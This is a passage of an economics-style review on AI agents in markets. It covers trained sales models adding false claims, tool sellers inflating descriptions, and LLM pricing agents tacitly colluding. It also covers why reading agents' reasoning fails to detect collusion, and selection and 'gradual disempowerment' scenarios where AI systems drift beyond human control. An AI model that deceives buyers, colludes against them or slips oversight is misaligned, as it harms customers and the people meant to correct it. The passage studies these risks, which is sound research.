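The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about 27 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance, but Llama's fell. "Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source, such as 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78.

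False claims can't explain most of the gain in sales. Even if every pitch flagged as misleading had won, those pitches would account for only about 1.3 of Llama's 5.9 points. A seller could therefore probably remove the false claims and keep most of the gain. This makes the false claims look like a side effect that nobody checked for, rather than the forced trade implied by the "bargain" in the paper's title.

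### How far to trust a simulated audience

El and Zou's examples of their simulated customers are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When they replaced these characters with short demographic profiles, training still improved the win rates. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

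El and Zou also asked people to choose between sales pitches by the trained and the untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The reported significance somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treated each choice as independent even though 38 people made all the choices about the same 49 pairs of pitches. The participants also couldn't check a claim or return a disappointing product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications, which would reduce the problem.

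Later work casts doubt on a large general effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training on business results raised the deception rate by only 2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically clear. With another model and other training methods, the rate rose from 21% to between 23% and 25%, also too small a change to be conclusive.

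The experiment also leaves out a rival's response, because El and Zou matched each trained model against its untrained version. In a real market, the other seller could train its model too. Two equally well-trained sellers would again win half the sales each, while customers would face whatever false claims the training had added. Selection models can address whether the more deceptive AI models would then spread.

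### Claims that cost nothing to make

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) finds that a brand can beat an established rival in AI recommendations by claiming fabricated clinical evidence. Such claims help a brand about as much as a product rating 0.17 points higher, and they cost nothing to write. When several brands can make them, their incentives resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested competing claims about real products. They took ten Amazon data tools and ten Instagram data tools from an online store and ran each one beforehand to see which questions it could answer. A seller agent for each tool then rewrote the tool's description each round. It could see its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen them. Its only instruction was to get chosen more often, and it was not trained to sell. The buyers were two widely used coding agents,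 Claude Code and Codex, which chose tools from the descriptions alone.

Sellers running on all five models began to overstate what their tools could do. With four of the models, buyers still found tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions and started choosing by position in the list. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, compared with 28% for picking a tool at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

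On Amazon, the final descriptions by Gemini's sellers contained an average of 4.7 claims that went beyond the evidence they had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. All five had the same incentive, so a contest model could predict the pressure to exaggerate but not how far each seller would go. The most capable tool's share of buyers' choices also fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform.

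Tang and colleagues hid vendors' names and usage figures from the buyers, and each question began a new session. A seller therefore lost no reputation when its tool failed. If buyers could remember which tools had failed, they could stop choosing them, and a seller that made false claims would then lose future business.

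## Repeated pricing games: when agents cooperate against buyers

Memory can also hurt buyers, because sellers that remember one another's past prices can keep prices high if each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with their own. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers have made no agreement. Collusion generally violates competition law only if there is an agreement, as Lee points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), so pricing programs that reach high prices independently may not break the law.

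### When a high price holds

Suppose N sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. At a common high price, no higher than a monopolist would charge, the sellers make a total profit of π per round, or π/N each. A seller that charges a cent less gets almost all of π, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything from then on. With δ again as the weight of the next round compared with this one, holding the price is worth

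π/N + δπ/N + δ²π/N + … = π/[N(1 − δ)].

This is at least π if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99. More sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share of the high profit to lose, while an undercutter still gains the whole market.

Frequent price changes make the condition easy to meet. A firm that values a dollar next year at 91 cents today has a δ of 0.91 if prices change once a year, just enough for ten sellers. If prices change every minute, its δ is 0.9999998, enough for five million sellers. However, the relevant length of a round is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If they check prices once a day, an undercutter keeps a full day's gain however fast its own software is.

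Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general condition for two sellers whose products may differ. Let C be a seller's profit at the high price, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and W its profit in the price war that follows. The high price holds if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − W).

The same formula works for more sellers. In Lee's four-seller market, C is 0.201 at the price that maximises joint profit, and W is 0.082. The best undercut yields about 0.355, so δ must be at least 0.56. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 the first formula would give because an undercutter here wins only some of its rivals' customers.

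If rivals notice a price cut only with probability ρ, the first condition becomes δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − 1 + ρ). Two sellers that notice one cut in ten then need a δ of at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 if they notice every cut.

As in the repeated review game, patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the first condition π cancels out, so sellers patient enough to hold the monopoly price can also hold any lower price, down to cost. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that these theorems establish which outcomes can last, but don't predict which one a given learning process will select. To predict that, we have to look at how the agents choose their prices.

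### How learning programs reach high prices

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the program moves its estimate for the price it charged towards

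profit in this round + δ × value of the best price in the new situation.

Each program usually charged the price with the highest estimated payoff but sometimes tried a random one, and it experimented less over time. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, yet their profits were typically about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, according to Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*.

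Nisan and Zerah attribute this to the second term in the formula, which lets a program learn that cutting its price leads to both sellers charging low prices. The program can then avoid the cut even when it would raise its immediate profit.

A large class of programs provably can't collude in such a market. These programs learn to stop charging a price if some other price would have earned more in almost every past round. Very high prices earn less than somewhat lower ones whatever the rival charges, so both programs abandon them. The next-highest prices then earn less than lower ones, so the programs abandon those too, and this continues until both charge close to the competitive price almost all the time.

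The proof still holds if the programs remember past prices and learn separately for each situation. It fails for programs that sacrifice profit now for profit later, which Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to do. Programs without explicit foresight can also fail to compete. A common guarantee for learning programs is that in the long run they do at least as well as the best single fixed price would have done. Nisan and Zerah construct programs that meet this guarantee and still keep prices arbitrarily high in a market where buyers must buy from one of two sellers.

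### Punishment or too little experimentation?

Researchers disagree about what keeps prices high in simulations like Calvano's. Calvano's programs learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price, which is how tacit collusion works in theory. But Lee also describes studies by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by den Boer and colleagues (2022), in which prices that look collusive can arise because programs experiment too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

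Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that can't be punishing anyone, because they ignore their rivals' prices altogether. In one of their simulated markets, expected sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price,

and each seller maximises revenue. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08.

Suppose the two sellers' prices happened to rise and fall together in the past. When a seller's price rose by 1, its sales fell by only 0.6, because its rival's price rose too. A seller that looks only at its own prices and sales concludes that demand is 2.5 − 0.6p and charges the collusive price, 2.5/1.2 = 2.08. If the two prices had moved independently, each seller would have seen its sales fall by the full 1, and both would have ended up charging 1.56.

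When Wu and Zeevi's sellers gradually reduced their experiments, prices ended near the competitive level in one run, near the collusive level in another and between the two in a third. When the sellers did not reduce their experiments, prices became competitive. A seller that takes its rivals' prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, and if all sellers do so, prices again become competitive.

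The right response depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If sellers charge too much because they have experimented too little, any of them can gain by testing a lower price, and a rule requiring more testing would help buyers. If they keep prices high by threatening to punish price cuts, more testing would only confirm that cutting the price is unprofitable.

Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied local petrol markets in Germany with two competing firms, where margins rose after both firms had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. A repeated game predicts this pattern if keeping prices high requires two programs that respond to each other. But two programs that both experimented too little might produce the same pattern, so this evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

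Learning programs like these can also take a long time to settle. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, markets of standard programs that couldn't work out what other prices would have earned took a median of 600,000 rounds to reach the competitive range, which is more than a year at one price change per minute.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In the two-prompt experiment mentioned earlier, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market, where a unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.93. In every round, each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or retaliation, describe how demand worked,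 or reveal that the rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations of 300 rounds with each prompt. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that stressed profitability brought total profit close to what a monopolist would earn. The other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price can increase sales, led to lower prices than the profitability prompt did.

The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, as a punishment strategy would require. In the August 2026 version of the study, the high prices persist with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

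*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* replicated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and confirmed that a few innocuous-looking lines in the prompt affect prices, though prices were lower than in the original experiment. With the prompt about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

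Sellers can also cooperate without charging the same price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models selling several products divided the market between them without communicating. In another study it cites, platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of buyers' shopping agents.

### Sellers with different goals or information

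In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, both agents usually had the same model, goal and information. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions in the same market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds each. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one agent had instructions to care only about the current round, the price was 10% above the competitive level. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, the price was 7% above it.

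Both results agree with the theory. An impatient seller has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish the rival for cutting them. Prices also failed to settle when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, and stayed within 8% of the competitive level. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made almost no difference, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

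Differences between sellers don't always bring prices down even to the monopoly level. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, while a monopolist would charge $1.93. The price fell to $2.00 when one agent was impatient and to $2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices.

Keppo and colleagues also added sellers. They measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, but the competitive price falls when more sellers enter. The table compares each result with the competitive price for the same number of sellers.

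| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Excess over competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers charged more than two did, and their price matched the monopoly price for a market with three sellers. Prices fell only when a fourth and fifth seller were added. With five sellers, the lowest price any seller charged in the last round was $1.51, at least 15% above the competitive price for a market of that size. Keppo and colleagues describe this market as close to competitive, but they compare the $1.51 with $1.47 (a 3% difference), which is not the competitive price for five sellers.

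The agents' instructions gave the discount factor δ as 0.95, and five sellers need a δ of at most 0.8 to sustain collusion, so impatience can't explain why prices fell. The sellers more likely had trouble settling on one of the many prices they could have sustained. Consistent with this, the five agents' written reasoning became more defensive and uncertain.

### Mixing models from different companies

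Lee asked whether variety also helps when all sellers have the same goal and information but use models from different companies. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, using low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran every combination 20 times and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

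| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the profit gap captured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Across all combinations, mixed markets captured 31% of the gap and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to have high prices because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and stopped adjusting after about 30 rounds. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less profitable than the average uniform market. No result for a particular pair of models remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

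Lee's result and the one by Keppo and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed what a seller was trying to achieve, what it could see, or whether it was a language model. Lee changed only which language model each seller used. A high price requires only that sellers be patient, watch each other's prices and prefer stability, and two sellers using models from different companies can meet all three conditions.

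Profits in the GPT markets were low because sellers drifted to prices so high that many buyers left, not because sellers competed. Both sellers and buyers did worse than under a monopoly. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. These sellers were not colluding successfully. In coordination-game terms, they were stuck at an outcome where lower prices would have helped both sellers and buyers.

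Sellers rarely punished undercutting, even in the profitable markets. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this in the market they shared with Gemini, where they charged about six cents less and earned more for the rest of the game.

In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, by contrast, agents did respond to price cuts. Those markets had two sellers instead of Lee's four, and the agents saw 100 past rounds instead of 20. Lee also set the models to reason as little as possible. Any of these differences could explain why punishment was weaker in Lee's experiments, but neither study tests them separately.

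### What the agent sees and how it sets prices

How a firm sets up a language model to choose prices can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues tested this in markets where all buyers go to the cheapest seller and most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price. In one setup, similar to the one used by Fish and colleagues, the model saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round. Two such agents could keep prices high. In the other setup, the model saw a summary of its own profits and, every 25 rounds, assigned a probability to each possible price. Software then drew the price for each round from those probabilities. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price.

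In the first setup, agents can easily notice and maintain a common high price. In the second, an agent that tries a high price and loses its customers sees only that its profit fell, so it shifts towards lower prices. This difference may explain why some studies find collusion among language models and others don't. The second setup also costs less to run because the firm calls the model less often, so some firms may choose the more competitive design just to save money.

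When Bichler and colleagues mixed different setups in one market, prices sometimes kept moving up and down without settling. One agent set a high price, and the other regularly undercut it to win customers, but both sellers' prices stayed above cost. A model that solves only for a stable equilibrium price would not capture this pattern.

Together, the theory and these experiments predict that prices will be highest when a few patient agents can see one another's prices and respond quickly, even if nobody intends this outcome. More sellers should lower prices, though going from two to three may not be enough. Differences in the agents' goals, information or type of program should also lower prices, whereas using the same kind of language model from different companies protects buyers much less.

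### Why reading the agents' reasoning is not enough

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, September 2026) reports that regulators can't reliably detect collusion by reading the reasoning that language models often write before they act. Lee and Park had nine language models set prices in markets with two and three sellers. From each agent's written reasoning, they extracted the factors the agent claimed to consider, such as its rival's price or its own sales. They then tested statistically which of these factors predicted its later prices.

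With three sellers, GPT-5's account of which rivals it was tracking matched its behaviour perfectly, yet it charged more than the competitive price in both kinds of market. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate but explained poorly what drove its prices. A regulator therefore can't treat honest reasoning as a sign of competitive prices.

Searching for suspicious words would work even worse. In Lee's experiment, collusion came up in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, more than for any other model, although half of the markets with only DeepSeek sellers ended close to the competitive price. It came up in 0.1% of GPT's notes, and markets with only GPT sellers had the highest average price.

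A regulator who looked only at profits would also have missed the GPT markets, because their sellers earned less than competitive sellers do. The regulator would need to compare prices with an estimate of the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand. Researchers set both in a simulation, but in a real market a regulator has to estimate them, often from data that the sellers control.

### Ways to bring prices down

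The simplest measure is to tell agents not to collude. In Keppo and colleagues' test with GPT-5-mini, this lowered the price charged by two patient agents from $2.31 to $1.04, almost down to cost. High prices can arise without any intent to collude, but for this model the instruction lowered them far more than any difference between sellers did.

Instructions worked less well in other experiments. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them. In a study Lee describes, where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. These experiments differ in the model, the wording and the kind of market, so we can't tell which of these made the instruction work. Firms also profit from high prices, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could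 check what every firm writes in its prompts.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* also tested two measures that don't rely on the agents obeying instructions. One subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, based on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel sets, but damages that rise with the overcharge do. In the experiment, the damages brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the clear difference between the two prompts. The other measure added a third seller that chose its prices at random. It had the strongest effect, pushing prices below that market's competitive benchmark. However, a real entrant would have to cover its costs, so it might join the high price instead of breaking it, as the third seller did in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues.

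Marketplaces can weaken collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers, a measure that Keppo and colleagues trace to Johnson and colleagues (2023). This increases D, the profit from undercutting, so sellers must be more patient to sustain a high price. Regulators can also limit what sellers know about one another. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic data. This approach is harder to apply to online shops, where a seller's agent can read rivals' public prices as easily as a buyer's agent can.

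## Selection models: which AI systems spread, and what is left for people

A selection model suits a market in which each AI system behaves in one fixed way, and the market changes because people copy the systems that do well and abandon the rest. In a pricing game, sellers choose what to charge, or their programs learn to. A selection model instead has a population of *types*, each with its own fixed behaviour, and predicts which types multiply.

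### From choosing players to a changing population

Let x be a type's share of the population, f the number of copies each of its members leaves in the next generation, and f̄ the average number for the whole population. The type's share in the next generation is

x′ = xf/f̄.

Game theorists call this the replicator equation. Suppose one type copies itself 1% faster than all the others. Its odds, x/(1 − x), then grow by 1% per generation. To go from 0.1% of the population to half, the odds have to grow 999-fold, which takes

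ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations.

That is almost 700 years if a generation lasts a year, but 29 days if it lasts an hour. A type that started ten times rarer would take only about 230 more generations, so its initial share matters much less than how fast it is copied.

A population is *evolutionarily stable* if a small number of slightly different newcomers can't spread in it. Let E(A, B) be the number of copies that type A leaves when it meets type B. A population of A is stable against newcomers of type B if E(A, A) > E(B, A). If the two are equal, it is still stable as long as E(A, B) > E(B, B), because A then does better in the rare meetings with newcomers.

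This applies to the review game if each firm's policy is fixed and its payoff is the number of copies it leaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm without review spreads in a population that keeps review, because it leaves 5 copies while the others leave 4. A population without review is stable, because a newcomer that keeps review leaves no copies while the others leave 2. In the coordination game, both populations are stable. In chicken, neither is, and the population settles with a third of firms going without review. These results match the stable outcomes for players who reason, although no firm has to understand the game.

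Selection and deliberate choice lead to different results when the type that multiplies fastest isn't the one that serves its owner or customer best. Suppose firms copied sales models in proportion to the sales each model won. A model like one of El and Zou's, which won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained version, would grow from 0.1% of the population to half in about 60 rounds, and any false claims it had learned to make would spread with it.

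### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) applies this idea to an economy in which AI helps to produce more AI. A machine, made up of hardware and software, turns electricity into output. Each unit of output can become either a consumption good or a new machine with the same software. One number, h, describes the software. The machine first makes h copies of itself, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods.

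Suppose a machine lasts one round and makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output from e units of electricity, and the economy has 100 units of electricity per round. People get the most consumption goods when there are 100 machines and each makes one copy of itself. With more machines, each would get too little electricity, and with fewer, the electricity would be underused.

| | Best outcome for people | Machines make only machines |
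|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| Copies per machine | 1 | 1 |
| Consumption goods in total | 100 | 0 |

In the first column, a consumption good, a machine and a unit of electricity can each sell for 1. A firm then pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, and earns 2 from the output. If a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1, whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

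If buyers know each machine's software exactly, the market can price these machines at zero. A firm that ran one on a unit of electricity would make 1.1 worthless copies and 0.9 consumption goods, losing 0.1 after paying for the electricity. No amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the firm leaves it switched off and the type dies out. But if all machines sell for 1 whatever their software, firms are indifferent between producing copies and consumption goods, and the machines with h = 1.1 spread even though buyers know the software. Ely and Szentes prove that under transparency, the best outcome is stable at some prices but not at others.

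If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity. The new type makes 1.1 copies per round and the standard type makes one, so the new type grows by 10% per round. Any h above 1 gives such an advantage. The only stable outcome is the one in the second column, where a machine has just enough electricity to replace itself. Different software can't make a machine leave more than one copy there, so no newcomer can grow faster.

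In this model, people own all the firms and all the electricity, and firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The price of everything people own still falls to zero, which leaves them with nothing. Nobody loses a wage and, unlike in the automation models, the problem isn't a lack of demand. This outcome doesn't require the machines to deceive anyone or want to survive.

### Why small deviations escape the price penalty

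In the main version of the model, a buyer sees a reading, accurate to within a, of how many copies the seller's machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome without consumption is still the only stable one, however small a is.

With a = 0.1, a standard machine gives readings between 0.9 and 1.1. All readings in that range carry the same price, because buyers believe that every such machine is standard. Only a reading above 1.1 exposes a machine that makes extra copies. Suppose large errors are rarer than small ones, with a probability that falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. A machine that makes 1 + d copies then gives a suspicious reading with probability

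d²/(2a²)

as long as d is no larger than a. Ely and Szentes consider the worst case for the new type, in which all copies with a suspicious reading are destroyed.

| Extra copies | Chance of a suspicious reading | Growth per round in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

When the deviation is ten times smaller, the copying advantage is also ten times smaller, but the chance of exposure is a hundred times smaller. Below some size, just under 2% in this example, the advantage is therefore always greater than the penalty.

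The general proof uses the same comparison. If G(y) is the probability that the error is at most y, the new type leaves at least

(1 + d) × G(a − d)

copies per round. At d = 0 this equals 1. If g is the density of the errors, the slope at that point is G(a) − g(a), which is 1 − 0 = 1. The expression therefore exceeds 1 for small enough d, and the type spreads.

### What the result depends on

The proof requires g(a) to be zero, meaning that errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would have a 5% chance of exposure, five times its advantage. The proof would then fail, and low prices for suspicious readings could restrain such machines. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming the density is continuous. That is reasonable for many measurements, but might not be for a strict cut-off, such as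 an exact count of the computing power a system has used.

The theorem also doesn't establish how long the decline takes. In the example with a = 0.1, the type with 1% extra copies needs at most about 1,400 rounds to go from 0.1% of the population to half. If readings were ten times as precise, the fastest-growing type in the worst case would have only 0.01% extra copies and need about 138,000 rounds. The stability result is the same in both cases, but people would be in a much better position in the second because they would have far longer to notice the problem.

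In the model, a buyer judges a machine by a single reading. With software, buyers could pool readings, because thousands of machines may run the same code. Averaging over 10,000 machines cuts the typical measurement error in the example from 0.04 to 0.0004, which makes a 1% deviation easy to see. Pooling works less well if only a few copies deviate and nobody can tell which.

Ely and Szentes also assume that people can't modify a machine's software and that every machine installs its own code on the machines it builds. If owners could install approved code on each new machine, a deviation would last only one generation. AI developers currently decide which model to copy and what to train next, so these assumptions fit a future in which AI systems control more of that process.

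Two further assumptions make the outcome starker. Ely and Szentes compare only equilibria in which all machines are of one type, so the theorem does not cover a market that settles on a mixture. They also assume that surplus machines cannot be discarded for free, though they say that free disposal would complicate the analysis without changing its results qualitatively. The model shows one way that well-functioning prices can fail to keep AI useful to people, but it does not estimate how likely or how fast such a failure would be.

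### The production web and gradual disempowerment

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar danger without a formal model. In its scenario of a "production web", companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside the web. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

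Critch tells the story several times, varying whether software replaces managers or engineers first and whether banks are bypassed or automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same because competition rewards whichever company takes the next step. On this view, correcting or shutting down one AI system would not be enough, because another would take its place. Critch recommends both giving individual systems better aims and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

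Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies serve people because they have depended on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and their wishes have less influence on what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to competitors that don't.

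They apply the same reasoning to governments and culture. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs their work and taxes. Harmful ideologies have been limited because movements that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit. The firms that gain from automation can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

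Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well while most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The second outcome is harder to support, because people who own the land and energy could charge a high price or refuse to sell.

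### Would firms still spend on their owners?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Critch that competition may determine how much firms produce and save, but not what their owners do with the proceeds. A firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders would automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently as its rivals. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it would to secure electricity for factories. He asked which decision by a faithful AI chief executive would leave its shareholders without food or oxygen.

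One answer is that firms that pay their owners grow more slowly than firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this handicap is tiny, and its size may matter less than it seems. Suppose all firms earn 10% a year. Half reinvest everything, while the other half pay a tenth of their earnings to their owners and so grow by 9%. After a century, the paying firms' share of all capital has fallen from half to 29%, but the firms and their payments to owners are both about 5,500 times as large as at the start.

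Selection models predict shares of a total, but people's living standards depend on the amount they have. The two move together when something limits total growth. If land or electricity kept total capital constant in this example, the paying firms' holdings would shrink with their share, which would be about 0.01% after a thousand years. Ely and Szentes assume a fixed supply of electricity, which is partly why consumption disappears in their model instead of growing more slowly than the number of machines. Christiano considers war and insecure property rights the more serious danger, since they could take resources from people who still own them.

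Critch answers that faithfulness is a matter of degree. If an AI system preserved 99.99% of its owner's aims at each step, almost none of them would remain after a million steps. He also expects company boards to stop checking their AI executives' decisions because checking slows a firm down. The boards are then in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms that drop human review, even if every AI executive follows its board's instructions.

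### Natural selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks made the most explicitly biological argument in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it before criticising it. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three. Selection in nature usually produces selfish behaviour, and altruism arises only under special conditions, so he expects the AI systems that prevail to be selfish and to seek dominance. He also expects them to evolve much faster than any animal.

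Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but not the conclusion, because dog breeding also meets them and has produced many obedient and gentle dogs. Breeders achieved this by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. What selection favours depends on who controls reproduction. People still control it for AI, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other models. AI development also differs from natural evolution because developers borrow ideas from one another's systems, which mixes the lines of descent, and sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it in small steps.

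This doesn't make AI safe. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour self-preservation and dominance, as it does in the wild, among AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

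A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, but the argument was supposed to explain how selfishness arises. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

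Ely and Szentes supply a possible reason. The buyers in their model are like breeders. They pay for useful machines and can reject bad ones, but they can't see small deviations, and those deviations add up. The machines have no intentions to hide. The disagreement then depends on whether breeders can measure the traits they care about accurately enough, and can correct a whole line of systems once they see it drifting. Dog breeders can watch a dog for years and decide whether to breed from it. A firm that buys services from fast-changing AI systems, some of them built by other AI systems, may have neither the time to observe them nor control over which systems are built next.

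### A trading model in which powerful AI adds nothing

Even without copying, people could gain nothing from AI if the money they spend on it never comes back to them. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model agents that repeatedly spend fixed shares of their money on their own production or on one another's. The total amount of money stays constant, and each agent cares only about its long-run average benefit.

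Suppose agent A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends on its own production and b from each dollar it spends with agent B. A spends a share p of its money with B, and B spends a share q of its money with A. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so its benefit per round is

q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q).

Raising p increases this only if q(b − a) > a. Since q can't exceed 1, A gains by buying from B only if b is more than twice a. Buying something only 50% better isn't worthwhile, because a dollar that A spends on itself is available again next round, while a dollar that goes to B is away from A at least half the time.

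The table shows the payoffs if each agent spends all or none of its money with the other. Each starts with half the money, and a dollar spent on its own production is worth 1.

| Value of a dollar spent with the other agent | Both buy | Only one buys | Neither buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 each | 0 for the buyer, 1 for the other | 0.5 each |
| 3 | 1.5 each | 0 for the buyer, 1 for the other | 0.5 each |

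The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, so trade can last only in the second.

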